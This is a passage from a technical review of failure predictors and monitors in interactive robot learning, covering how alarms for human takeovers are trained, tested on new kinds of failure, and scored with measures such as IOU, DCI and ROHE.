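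Replaying old failures helps with the shortage of examples. Luijkx and colleagues favour recent, confident mistakes when they choose which examples the policy trains on. If the teacher has just rejected a plan the robot was 90% sure of, then with their settings that plan comes up about 60 times as often as an equally confident plan the teacher has just approved, and about twice as often as a similar mistake from the start of training. They give each of these frequent examples less weight to avoid biasing the policy. In simulation, this method helped the robot adapt when the researchers changed the objects it had to pack.

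The fleet study gets more out of each failure in another way, by using it to choose which moments from successful rollouts to train the policy on more often. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed rollout and finds similar moments, typically ten, in successful ones. With 16 robots packing phones, the success rate was 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when training drew evenly on all successes.

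Both methods improve policies, but neither study tests them on a failure predictor. A predictor's old failure labels also need to be checked, because the current policy may no longer fail in the same situations. In simulation, researchers could restart the current policy from the moments before an old takeover and drop the label if the policy now succeeds. On a real bench, they could reduce the weight of old labels with each update, quickly for mistakes the policy has stopped making and hardly at all for failures such as a gear on the floor.

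A monitor with fixed settings, such as the one in *Reward-DAgger*, doesn't learn from takeovers, so it avoids both stale and selective labels. But failures still become rarer as the policy improves, so a false alarm rate that is tolerable for a weak policy may overwhelm the operators of a strong one.

### How often working robots need help

Takeover rates in real use vary widely. At Chef Robotics' sandwich station, Sa and colleagues recorded about two and a half takeovers per rollout, so takeovers are not yet rare there. They are much rarer for delivery robots in Seoul. In *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, Lee (2026) reports figures from Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery app and operates more than 20 robots in the Gangnam district. After almost two years of service, the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Interventions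 per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

The 99.2% is a share of distance, not of journeys, despite the article's title. If every trip were two kilometres long and included 16 metres of remote control at a difficult crossing, the robots would still reach 99.2% without completing any delivery alone. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously, which at this rate implies about 56 kilometres with human help. That could be 560 interventions of 100 metres or 5,600 of 10 metres, and a failure predictor would have ten times as many examples in the second case.

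The drop to one-eighth is also hard to interpret because the company changed how it supervises the robots. Operators used to watch every robot continuously. Now the system gives them a task only when it flags a robot as needing help. Some of the drop may come from robots learning to avoid problems, some from operators no longer taking over unnecessarily out of nervousness, and some from problems going unnoticed. Lee also reports that the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% while the average distance per order rose by 17%. If many more robots were getting stuck unnoticed, deliveries would probably have become slower, so most of the improvement is likely to be real. A count of the robots that got into trouble without triggering a request for help would be more direct evidence, but Woowa Brothers' published figures don't include one.

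## Whether predictors recognise new kinds of failure

Retraining tends to remove a robot's common failures first, so a growing share of the failures that remain may be ones the predictor has rarely or never seen. For the gear arm, a failure can be new in four ways:

- It can be a new instance of a known failure. The gear tilts to the left, whereas every tilted gear in the log leaned to the right.
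- It can be a new type of failure. A loose cable snags the gripper for the first time.
- It can occur in a new task. The arm now folds towels, but its predictor learned from gears.
- It can come with a new policy or operator. A retrained policy makes different mistakes, or a different person decides when to take over.

A predictor can handle one of these and fail at another. For example, the first Blocker for Road Runner stopped many ordinary deaths but missed those that happened in a corner of the screen.

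### What a classifier does far from its data

Suppose a predictor receives only two numbers: x, the gear's tilt in degrees, and y, how many centimetres a loose cable reaches into the workspace. Its training log contains normal steps with tilts near 0 and failure steps with tilts near 10. No cable has ever come loose, so y is always 0. After training, the classifier's failure score is

1 / (1 + e^−(x − 5 + wy)),

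where w is the weight on the cable. The table shows the scores for three values of w.

| w | Level gear, no cable | Gear tilted by 10°, no cable | Level gear, cable 10 cm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | below 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

All three versions fit the log equally well, because y is 0 in every training example and w has no effect. The score for the cable therefore depends on the training procedure, not the data. Many procedures penalise large weights, which pushes w towards 0 and makes the cable look like normal operation. More takeovers for tilted gears wouldn't change this. Likewise, the data don't determine how a neural network that works on camera images responds to features that didn't vary in its training images.

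A novelty detector does better here, because the scene with the cable lies 10 units from the nearest training example and any threshold below 10 flags it. But the detector would also flag a cable lying safely out of the arm's way, because distance measures how unusual a scene is, not how dangerous. And if the arm picks up the wrong gear and holds it perfectly straight, x and y are both 0, so neither method can detect the mistake.

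### Two alarms in the takeover-trained systems

The 2023 monitor combines a failure classifier trained on takeovers with a novelty check. Liu and colleagues tested each module alone on the two simulated tasks, nut assembly and threading, with the policy from the third round. The combined success rate was higher with both modules than with either one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the novelty check detects broad changes in the scene, while the classifier detects subtle changes at critical moments.

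*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* reports a more detailed comparison for Sirius-Fleet. An operator watched the robot throughout and took over when a state looked unsafe. The researchers then ran the monitor on the recordings and measured the percentage overlap between its alarms and the takeovers. The last column is calculated from the two single-module figures and shows the overlap the modules would reach together if their alarms were unrelated.

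| Task | Novelty alone | Failure classifier alone | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a coffee mug | 85.1 | 87.0 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Turn off a microwave | 54.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| Turn off a tap | 11.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 45.7 |
| Open a double door | 42.8 | 63.3 | 78.4 | 79.0 |

The paper doesn't explicitly define its figures, so the calculation below assumes they are the share of human takeovers that the monitor also flagged. For the tap, the novelty detector misses 88.7% of takeovers and the classifier misses 61.2%. If the misses were unrelated, both modules would miss 0.887 × 0.612, or 54%, and together they would catch the other 46%. The measured results are within three percentage points of this calculation on every task. The two modules therefore miss different takeovers about as often as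 two unrelated alarms would.

On this reading, adding a second alarm can't lower the overlap, so the pair's higher figures don't show that it is better overall. If each module wrongly flagged 5% of normal steps, and those errors were also unrelated, the pair would wrongly flag almost 10%. The comparison leaves out these false alarms, though Sirius-Fleet's good results in live use suggest that they were tolerable.

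Most trouble with the tap probably began in scenes that looked ordinary, since its novelty figure was low. In an example rollout, the operator stepped in when the robot aimed beside an object, when it paused at the grasp, and when its arm failed to bend down. The classifier flagged all three moments, but the novelty detector missed the pause. A pause can look like a normal view that lasts too long, which is hard to detect from the distance between single embeddings.

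Neither study kept a type of failure out of training to test on it. When only the novelty detector caught a takeover, the cause may have been a new type of failure or a familiar one in an unusual position. The results support using two alarms, but they don't show how well either one catches types of failure missing from the training data.

### Pausing to ask about unfamiliar scenes

*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) tested a monitor on types of fault that its training data lacked. A robot arm replays recorded movements on a test board, where it picks up a peg, opens a small door and places the peg. A camera near the gripper films the scene, and a network compresses each frame into 12 numbers. The monitor computes a risk score from these numbers and the time since the movement began. If the score exceeds 0.5, the robot pauses and asks a person whether the scene is safe or risky.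 The system adds the answer to its training data, and retraining takes 16 to 36 seconds.

The score comes from a Gaussian process, a method that compares each new point with the training examples. It produces an estimate μ, which is near 0 for safe scenes and near 1 for risky ones, and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the examples. The risk score is

r = μ + σ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Close to a safe example, both terms are near 0. Close to a risky one, μ is near 1. Far from every example, μ falls back to 0 but σ rises to its maximum. If that maximum is 1, the score is 1 and the robot pauses.

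A length scale λ determines what counts as far. Two points that differ by d in one feature have similarity k = e^(−d²/2λ²). With a single safe example and no noise, σ = √(1 − k²), which passes 0.5 when d is about 0.54λ. If λ is 5 cm for the loose cable, the robot pauses once the cable reaches 2.7 cm into the workspace.

The Gaussian process learns a separate length scale for each feature, so it partly shares the classifier's problem. If no cable has come loose before, the data don't determine the cable's length scale, λ. If λ were 100 cm, a cable reaching 10 cm into the workspace would score only 0.1, and the robot would continue. Vanc and colleagues found that stopping training too early left poor length scales and made new faults harder to detect. With more than 16 numbers per frame, the length scales became so short that even familiar scenes looked uncertain.

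They trained the monitor on four to ten runs of each movement. The known faults included a door in the wrong position, a missing or misaligned peg, and a cable caught in the gripper. The new faults were human hands and clutter, such as tangled cables. The table shows the percent correct for the Gaussian process and an ordinary neural network classifier.

| Movement | Known faults, Gaussian process | Known faults, classifier | New faults, Gaussian process | New faults, classifier |
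|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the peg | 91.8 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 39.5 |
| Open the door | 99.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 28.2 |
| Place the peg | 94.6 | 93.9 | 73.9 | 52.1 |

Over all three movements, the Gaussian process caught 85 of 100 faults of new types and the classifier caught 38. The classifier was nearly as good as the Gaussian process on known types, so a test with only those would have shown little of the difference. Faults of known types varied between runs, for example in the angle of the peg, so the scores on them show that both methods handle new instances of known types well.

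The test made novelty relatively easy to detect because a hand in front of the camera is conspicuous, the arm followed almost the same path every time, and the laboratory conditions were steady. A learned policy that varies its route would produce many more unfamiliar but harmless views. All 100 test cases were faults, so a monitor that always paused would have scored 100%.

Asking the person helps with false alarms, because a "safe" answer makes a harmless scene familiar to the predictor. In the tests with known faults, most of the remaining errors came from runs that differed from the training data, and adding a few such runs to the training set removed nearly all of these errors. The novelty check in the 2023 monitor can't learn this way because it compares new scenes only with the original demonstrations, so it might call a person about the same harmless cable in every round. Pausing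 also has to be safe, which is true for an arm above a bench but not for a robot pouring hot water.

### New tasks

*SAFE* tests detectors on tasks for which they have no training rollouts. Just before a vision-language-action policy outputs an action, it computes a long vector of internal features. *SAFE* feeds this vector to a network with only one or two layers, to avoid overfitting the training tasks. In one version, the network outputs a value between 0 and 1 at each step and adds up the values as the rollout continues. Training pushes the total up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones.

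The table gives this detector's ROC-AUC as a percentage, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50. The rival method compares each feature vector directly with its nearest neighbours among stored vectors from successes and failures. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are both simulated benchmarks. The researchers set aside three of ten LIBERO tasks and one of four SimplerEnv tasks per robot, and repeated the test with different splits.

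| Policy and benchmark | *SAFE*, seen tasks | *SAFE*, unseen tasks | Nearest neighbours, seen tasks | Nearest neighbours, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 | 92.1 | 84.6 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 71.3 |
| Average | 81.4 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

The drop on unseen tasks averaged 3.4 points but varied widely between policies. The detector lost nothing with OpenVLA and almost ten points with π₀-FAST. A second version, which uses an LSTM, fell from an average of 82.3 on seen tasks to 77.0 on unseen ones. The nearest-neighbour method was as good as *SAFE* on seen tasks, but its score dropped more than twice as much on unseen ones.

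The detector probably transfers to unseen tasks because each policy fails in similar ways whatever the task, so many of the failures on those tasks were not new. In LIBERO, the main failure of π₀-FAST is unstable movement that carries the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. OpenVLA usually fails by freezing or shaking in the middle of a task.

The results on a real robot arm fit this explanation. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, including closing a door and unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. No method exceeded 64 on the unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that the failures had less in common because the tasks were more diverse.

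An alarm also needs a threshold that suits the new task. *SAFE* sets its threshold from successful rollouts of the training tasks, using a method that limits the false alarm rate as long as new rollouts resemble the training ones. An unseen task breaks this condition, so the false alarm rate may exceed the limit. *Reward-DAgger* also reused a monitor's settings on new tasks in its transfer tests, without separating out new types of failure.

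In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of labels a monitor needs. They first train a model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings from 12 tasks. It learns to predict how commands will change the scene, to infer the commands from the change, and to fill in hidden parts of the current view. They then train it on a small set of recordings in which people have marked the task phase, any failure, and the point of completion.

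This preparation helped much more with phases than with failures. The model identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time with 52 labelled recordings and 93.6% with 100. Its average precision for failures rose from 45.9% to 72.0% over the same range. Robometer, the progress model used in *Reward-DAgger*, reached 59.4% after training on the same 52 recordings, but fell behind with 100, at 67.7%. Its earlier training included many failed attempts, which may explain its lead with 52 recordings, although that training also included far more data of every kind. These results suggest that ordinary robot recordings can teach a model what a task looks like, but that examples of failure remain valuable.

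All four test tasks were part of the labelled training set, so the study doesn't test the monitor on tasks without labels. Two of the four were missing from the unlabelled recordings, but this is a much weaker form of novelty. In live trials on two of the tasks, the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures when a real robot packed reels and 11 of 12 when a simulated robot sorted tools. Ajith and colleagues don't report whether any of these failures were of a new type.

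### New policies and operators

A monitor such as *RoboMonitor*, which uses only camera images and the instruction, can keep running when the policy changes because its inputs still mean the same thing. *SAFE* depends on the policy's internal features, which differ between models, so the researchers trained a separate detector for each one. A monitor whose inputs stay the same may still give poor warnings, because the new policy may fail in ways that were not in the monitor's training data.

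There is less evidence about new operators. One person supervised each task in the 2023 study, and five people took part in the Sirius-Fleet experiments. Neither study trained a predictor on one person's takeovers and tested it on another's. Such a test would have to measure recognition and timing separately, since a predictor trained on a patient operator's takeovers might recognise every failure but raise the alarm late.

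### A leave-one-type-out test

*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could support a direct test of whether predictors recognise new types of failure. The data cover 629 failures of one vision-language-action policy on ten groups of simulated kitchen and study tasks. For each failure, an annotator recorded its type and marked an interval from the earliest frame at which it may have begun to a frame by which it had certainly happened.

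The benchmark tests whether policies can learn from human recoveries. On the three easier difficulty levels, a policy trained on these recoveries recovered from 51.9% of held-out failures, compared with 22.5% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Li and colleagues did not train a failure predictor, but their annotations could be used to test one.

| Type of failure | Training side | Held-out side |
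|---|---|---|
| Wrong placement | 78 | 117 |
| Wrong object | 82 | 108 |
| Collision | 34 | 60 |
| Missed grasp | 25 | 37 |
| Stuck | 11 | 26 |
| Dropped object | 12 | 25 |
| Drawer not closed | 3 | 11 |

The held-out failures come from different random seeds, which vary the starting conditions of a rollout. Every type appears on both sides, and so do the same tasks. A predictor trained and tested on this split would therefore face new instances of known failures. Testing it on a new type, such as collisions, would take a few changes:

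1. Remove all 34 collisions from the training side, and train the predictor on the other 211 failures and a set of successful rollouts.
2. Train a second copy on 211 failures that include the collisions, by removing 34 failures of other types instead.
3. Set each copy's threshold so that it raises an alarm in 5% of successful rollouts that neither copy has seen.
4. Run both copies on the 60 held-out collisions, and count the alarms that come by the end of the marked interval or within a fixed time after it.
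5. Repeat the process for the other types, and for a failure classifier, a novelty detector and a combination of the two.

If the second copy detected 45 of the 60 collisions and the first detected 24, the lack of collisions in training would have lowered the detection rate by 35 percentage points, from 75% to 40%. Without the second copy for comparison, part of that drop could be due to training on fewer failures. Setting the same false alarm rate for every method would also fix the weakness in the Sirius-Fleet comparison, because the combined monitor would no longer benefit from raising more alarms.

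The takeovers in the benchmark can't serve directly as realistic labels. Software chose their starting frames at random within the marked interval, so the operator never decided when to step in. To test a takeover-trained predictor, researchers could show people the recorded failures and ask them to press a button when they would take over. They could then label the steps before each press as failures, so that the labels would include errors from human timing.

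Failure types are also correlated with task and difficulty. Only one of the ten task groups involves closing a drawer, so unclosed drawers can hardly occur elsewhere. Of the 62 missed grasps, 55 come from the two hardest levels, which replace many familiar objects with new ones. Leaving missed grasps out of the training set would therefore also remove many of the failures that involve new objects. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping successes and other failures from the same tasks and levels in the training set, and by reporting results for each task separately.

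Some types of failure are too rare for a precise estimate of how often a predictor catches them. If it catches about half, the 95% margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points with 117 wrong placements but 30 points with 11 unclosed drawers.

Wrong objects and wrong placements make up 61% of all the failures, and they may be the hardest types to recognise without examples. The robot can pick up the wrong book as smoothly as the right one, so a novelty detector that ignores the instruction may not detect anything unusual. A classifier trained on drops and collisions would probably not flag the error either. A progress model that uses the instruction is more likely to recognise it, but its developers would need to check whether its earlier training included similar failures. If it did, the type might not be new to the model.

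Even this test covers only named types of failure. The annotation scheme included a label for other problems, but the annotator never used it. A deployed robot may eventually fail in a way that fits none of the seven types.

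## How to judge whether an alarm was right

An alarm sounds while the gear arm is holding a slightly tilted gear. The operator takes over, straightens the gear and pushes it onto its shaft. Researchers judge whether the alarm was right by different standards, which can disagree about the same alarm. Those who train predictors on takeovers check whether a person watching throughout would have stepped in at about that moment. Those who train on completed failures want to know whether the policy would have jammed the gear, which nobody can observe because the operator stepped in. Some developers of monitors that need no failure labels weigh the rescue against the operator's time, while others retrain the policy on the correction and measure how much it improves.

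### Agreement with a watching person

Liu and colleagues compared their 2023 monitor with a human supervisor. An operator watched every rollout and took over whenever a state looked unsafe. The researchers then ran several monitors on the recordings and compared the steps each one flagged with the steps the operator had marked by taking over.

Predicted failures were compared with the operator's takeovers using two measures. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of steps that both the monitor and the operator marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Distance to closest intervention (DCI) is the average of the distances from each takeover to the nearest predicted failure and from each predicted failure to the nearest takeover. A lower DCI is better.

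Suppose the operator's takeover marks steps 200 to 219. The table shows the scores for four monitors, with distances measured between the starts of the marked stretches.

| Steps the monitor flags | IOU | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| 200–219 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 0 |
| 190–209 | 10/30 = 0.33 | 10 |
| 190–209 and 50–59 | 10/40 = 0.25 | (10 + 10 + 150)/3 = 57 |
| 170–189 | 0/40 = 0.00 | 30 |

At the gear system's pace, the monitor in the last row warns the operator four seconds before the takeover. Its IOU is zero, but it may be the most useful of the four monitors for an operator who has to look up and reach for the controller.

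The paper doesn't make clear whether the operator's region covers the steps under human control or the steps just before the takeover. If it covers the steps under human control, a monitor with a perfect score would raise its alarm only after the operator had taken over. The failure classifier would also have trouble scoring well, because it learns to put those steps in a separate class.

| Task | IOU, takeover-trained monitor | IOU, ThriftyDAgger | DCI, takeover-trained monitor | DCI, ThriftyDAgger |
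|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 0.279 | 0.153 | 89.1 | 94.7 |
| Threading | 0.317 | 0.044 | 30.1 | 60.7 |
| Coffee pod packing | 0.205 | 0.089 | 37.7 | 76.5 |
| Gear assembly | 0.255 | 0.197 | 23.5 | 32.2 |

The takeover-trained monitor scored best on both measures in every task. The other two monitors, PATO and MoMaRT, had IOUs between 0.074 and 0.151.

The agreement is low in absolute terms. If the monitor and the operator mark stretches of equal length, an IOU of 0.205 means they share 34% of their steps, and an IOU of 0.317 means 48%. Two monitors that each flagged a random tenth of all steps would have an IOU of about 0.05, so ThriftyDAgger's agreement on threading may be no better than chance.

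It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the monitor's errors. The tunnel study showed that people watching the same robot step in at different times, so a second operator would also score below 1. Measuring the IOU between two operators would show how high a monitor could reasonably be expected to score.

Liu and colleagues credit most of their monitor's lead to learning from takeovers, but this also gives it an advantage in the test. Each task had one operator, so the training and test labels reflect the same person's habits. A predictor that copies that person's needless takeovers matches the test labels, while one trained on outcomes is marked wrong whenever it correctly raises no alarm before such a takeover. The scores are therefore good evidence that the monitor has learned when its operator steps in, but weaker evidence that it predicts failures.

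A reference that doesn't depend on takeovers would be fairer. *ReAP*, from a different group than the 2023 monitor, uses a vision-language model to estimate when each failed rollout began to go wrong. The score is this estimate minus the time of the alarm, divided by the length of the rollout. For example, an alarm at step 250 of a 500-step rollout scores +0.1 if the model estimates that the trouble began at step 300. The estimates are approximate because the model saw only 23 frames from each 535-frame rollout.

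The average warning time also includes only the failures that a detector caught. A detector that catches two failures in ten, both early, therefore looks better than one that catches nine slightly late. In the results for the OpenVLA policy, for example, one version of the *SAFE* detector had a longer average warning time but caught few of the failures. The monitor by Römer and colleagues had a higher balanced accuracy but tended to raise its alarm after the trouble had begun.

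### Failures prevented

The combined success rate, on which the 2023 monitor beat ThriftyDAgger, is closer to what a robot's owner cares about. But an alarm gets the same credit whether the operator rescued a failing robot or interrupted one that would have succeeded. The replays in *RESCUE* can separate the two cases, and the paper uses them to compare how much is lost by acting on a monitor's alarms with how much is lost by never intervening.

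The two main tests with strong policies did not show with statistical confidence, for any real monitor, that acting on its alarms gave a better overall result than leaving the robot alone. Some monitors did well on standard measures of detection and timing but not on this comparison. Changing the response to an alarm could improve the result without making the monitor worth using.

A fairly accurate monitor can still fail this test. Suppose a policy fails in 5 of 100 rollouts. The monitor catches 4 of the failures and raises 10 false alarms, and the interventions save 3 rollouts. Acting on all 14 alarms is worthwhile only if an intervention is less than 3/14 (about a fifth) as bad as a failure. If interventions sometimes spoil good attempts, or take as long as starting again, it is better not to intervene.

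The result shows that detecting failures well is not enough. The value of an alarm also depends on what the robot or the operator does next. The monitors may still be useful, since statistical uncertainty could hide a small benefit. The result also applies to strong policies, which leave few failures to prevent.

### Effort saved

Hoque and colleagues introduced return on human effort (ROHE) in *Fleet-DAgger* to score a whole fleet. For N robots and M people,

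ROHE = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1. Human time, measured in hundreds of time steps, covers both remote control and hard resets, in which a person physically restores a robot that can't continue. Adding 1 to human time in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

They used this score to compare ways of assigning helpers to robots. Their preferred method initially leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time on demonstrations. After that, it helps stuck robots first, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. With 100 simulated robots and 10 helpers, it had the highest ROHE on all three tasks (walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robot hand), by a factor of up to 8.8.

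A fleet can also get a high ROHE by asking for almost no help. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots with 10 helpers completes 40 tasks using 1,000 steps of human time. Its ROHE is 0.1 × 40/(1 + 10) = 0.36. Another fleet of the same size, also with 10 helpers, completes only 5 tasks but uses 20 steps of human time, so its ROHE is 0.1 × 5/(1 + 0.2) = 0.42. Hoque and colleagues saw this early in the cube task, where a method that ranked robots by uncertainty alone had a much higher ROHE despite very few successes. They also report successes, hard resets and idle time separately, which makes such cases easy to spot.

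The score also leaves out some of the helpers' work. Hoque and colleagues assume that helpers understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. In the simulations, trained controllers took the place of human helpers, so nobody had to work out what had gone wrong before taking over.

For a single robot, Liu and colleagues adapted the score to

normalised ROHE = success rate / (1 + H/T),

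where T is the total number of steps. If H is the number of steps under human control, H/T is the human share of the work. A person who controls the robot at every step and always succeeds scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A robot that works alone and fails half the time scores 0.5/(1 + 0) = 0.5 as well. Few owners would consider the two equally good.

Human effort lowers the score much less in this version than in the original formula, where doubling a large amount of human time cuts the score almost in half. Because H can't exceed T, even constant human control only halves the score. With a success rate of 95%, doubling the human share from 10% to 20% lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.79.

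The normalised score also trades failures against human help at a fixed rate, whether a failure wastes a minute or breaks the gripper. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time on its own scores 0.95, so human help that prevents every failure raises the score only if people control less than 5.3% of the steps. For a robot that already succeeds 99.5% of the time, the limit is 0.5%.

Papers also differ in what they count as H. Suppose a person watches 20 rollouts of 400 steps each. They take over once in 5 of the rollouts, for 120 steps each time, and 18 rollouts succeed. The score for these rollouts depends on the method of counting:

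| What H/T measures | H/T | Normalised ROHE |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per step | 5/8,000 | 0.90 |
| Share of steps under human control | 600/8,000 | 0.84 |
| Share of rollouts with a takeover | 5/20 | 0.72 |
| Share of steps with a person watching | 8,000/8,000 | 0.45 |

Liu and colleagues define H as the total number of interventions, but they probably counted steps rather than interventions. Counting interventions would give the figure in the first row, but a few takeovers among thousands of steps would hardly affect the score, and they say that full human monitoring lowered their score in the first round.

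*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* also describes H as the number of interventions. Its first-round score, under full supervision, is exactly 0.500 in simulation and on the real arm. The most likely explanation is that the researchers assumed perfect success and counted every supervised step, including those where the person only watched. The last-round estimates of human effort, 38% in simulation and 24% on the real arm, depend on this explanation.

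*Reward-DAgger* (Li and colleagues) uses the counting method in the third row. ROHE can rank methods within one of these papers, but comparing its scores between papers means little.

Hoque and colleagues' cube task also shows that a method can save human effort but train a worse policy. After training, they ran each policy for another 10,000 steps, with people performing only hard resets. The policy trained with their preferred method completed 6,033 tasks, while the one trained by helping robots at random completed 7,360. On the two walking tasks, their method was the best or tied for best.

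### What the robot learns from the correction

An alarm that leads to a takeover also determines where the human demonstration begins. Zhao and colleagues designed TimelyDAgger (September 2026) around this fact. Its monitor tracks the feature vector that the vision-language part of a vision-language-action policy passes to the part that generates actions.

Zhao and colleagues' monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which feature vectors from the policy's training demonstrations vary most. To score a new vector, it subtracts the average of those vectors, removes everything that lies along the main directions, and measures the length of what remains. If familiar vectors vary mainly along a horizontal line through the origin, the point (5, 0.2) scores 0.2 and (1, 3) scores 3. The point (50, 0.2) also scores 0.2, although it is far from anything familiar, so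 the monitor can miss an unusual state that differs from familiar ones mainly along a main direction.

The initial threshold comes from the highest scores in successful rollouts. When a new score exceeds the threshold, an expert takes over and finishes the task. The software then uses the expert's first few actions to judge the timing:

- If the expert first reverses the robot's last motion, the takeover was probably late, so the threshold goes down.
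- If the expert doesn't reverse the motion, and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the takeover was probably early, so the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise, the threshold stays the same.

Each change multiplies the threshold by e^−β or e^β, where β sets the step size. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 10 becomes 9.0 after a late takeover or 11.1 after an early one. A rollout without a takeover leaves the threshold unchanged even if it fails, so the monitor can learn from calling too late but not from missing a failure entirely.

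Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of takeover timing in a simulated drawer task in which the robot had to grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and the researchers trained a copy of the same policy on the demonstrations from each step, using the same number of expert actions each time. Success after retraining rose from 42% with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80.

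The fixed number of expert actions helps explain the gain. Suppose the task takes 150 steps and the expert can take 3,000 actions in total. If the expert takes over at the start, this allows 20 complete demonstrations, but much of each one shows the robot what it can already do. If the expert takes over at step 80, it allows about 43 shorter demonstrations, mostly of the difficult part.

Zhao and colleagues describe the trend only up to step 80, but their main comparison suggests that results get worse when the expert waits too long. In one condition, a stand-in for human-gated supervision, the expert takes over only after a preset sign of failure. On what appears to be the same drawer task, this led to 35% success after retraining, compared with 42% for complete demonstrations and 66% for TimelyDAgger. Across 15 combinations of task and policy, the late takeovers did worse than complete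 demonstrations in 12, and TimelyDAgger did best in 13. TimelyDAgger's 66% on the drawer task is still below the 78% from taking over at step 80, so its threshold may not have triggered the takeover at the best moment.

The stand-in probably makes human supervisors look worse than they are. When Zhao and colleagues tested a real robot that plugged in a cable, human-gated supervision did better than complete demonstrations but worse than TimelyDAgger. They report these results from "selected sequences" of 30 consecutive trials, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

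Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to judge demonstrations without retraining the policy. They score the share of expert actions that both belong to the part of the task the robot needs to learn and stay close to a successful example. The ranking of methods by this score usually resembled their ranking by success after retraining, with an average correlation of 0.72. But the researchers knew which part was difficult because they had changed it themselves. With a deployed robot, someone would first have to identify that part.

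*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) also judges alarms by what the policy learns, and it measures the operator's time. Its monitor compares the robot's view and planned motion with successful examples to decide when a person should take over and when the robot should resume. Across seven tasks with a two-armed robot, the average success rate started at 30.9%. After two rounds, it reached 80.0% with automatic switching, using 123 seconds of human control per task, and 68.6% when people chose when to switch, using 180 seconds. Collecting ten additional complete demonstrations per task took about 466 seconds and gave a success rate of 56.0%.

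Tang and Zhi attribute the monitor's advantage over manual switching to when takeovers ended, because people often kept control after the robot could have continued alone. These figures therefore don't show that the monitor started takeovers at better moments. An alarm can look better or worse depending on when the robot gets control back.

### The best moment to teach and the safest moment

According to Zhao and colleagues, the best time for the expert to take over and teach the robot is just before the part of the task it can't do, which is also a safe time because nothing has gone wrong yet. Waiting until step 80 presumably helped because, before then, the robot was still doing things it already did well. If the expert waits longer, the robot gets closer to an accident and the demonstration leaves out the start of the difficult part. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a simulated humanoid,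 longer takeover delays led to worse policies, which supports this view.

A robot can learn some useful skills only from situations in which it is close to failing. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), operators took over when failure seemed imminent, moved the robot back to a familiar state, and then completed the current part of the task. Policies trained on these recoveries did better than policies trained on ordinary HG-DAgger-style corrections. With five hours of data, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of attempts, while an earlier system had needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75.0% on a similar task.

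Their explanation is that backing away is easier to learn than a precise movement and gives the robot another try. If each try succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back away safely, it will succeed within three tries about 94% of the time. An operator who always steps in before anything goes wrong never records a recovery for the robot to copy.

*RaC* also casts doubt on how TimelyDAgger judges timing. Operators who follow *RaC*'s rule will often begin by reversing the robot's motion, which TimelyDAgger treats as a sign of a late takeover. With β = 0.1, ten such takeovers would lower the threshold to 37% of its original value. The monitor would then raise alarms at much smaller deviations, even though the reversals were a valuable part of the demonstrations.

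The drawer experiment provides little evidence about safety, because Zhao and colleagues replaced the human expert with a program and assumed that it could finish the task from any of the takeover states. A real operator needs time to react, and a real robot doesn't go wrong at the same step every time. Suppose errors are equally likely to begin anywhere between steps 70 and 110, and the operator needs 15 steps to take control. After an alarm at step 80, the operator has control at step 95, which is too late to prevent the error in five out of eight rollouts. An alarm at step 55 is always early enough, but the operator then spends an average of 20 steps demonstrating things the robot can already do.

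The right choice depends on how much harm an error would do. In one box-opening test, Tang and Zhi count an alarm as valid if it comes up to three seconds after a failed grasp. That delay is reasonable for a light lid but would be dangerous for a kettle of boiling water.

One compromise would be to take over early and shorten the demonstration afterwards. TimelyDAgger already checks whether the policy would have acted as the expert did, but only to adjust its threshold. The same check could be used before training to remove the opening steps where the policy and the expert agree. This would keep the demonstration focused on the difficult part, but it wouldn't save the operator any time. It also wouldn't produce the recoveries that *RaC* relies on, so operators would have to collect those on tasks where a mistake does no damage.
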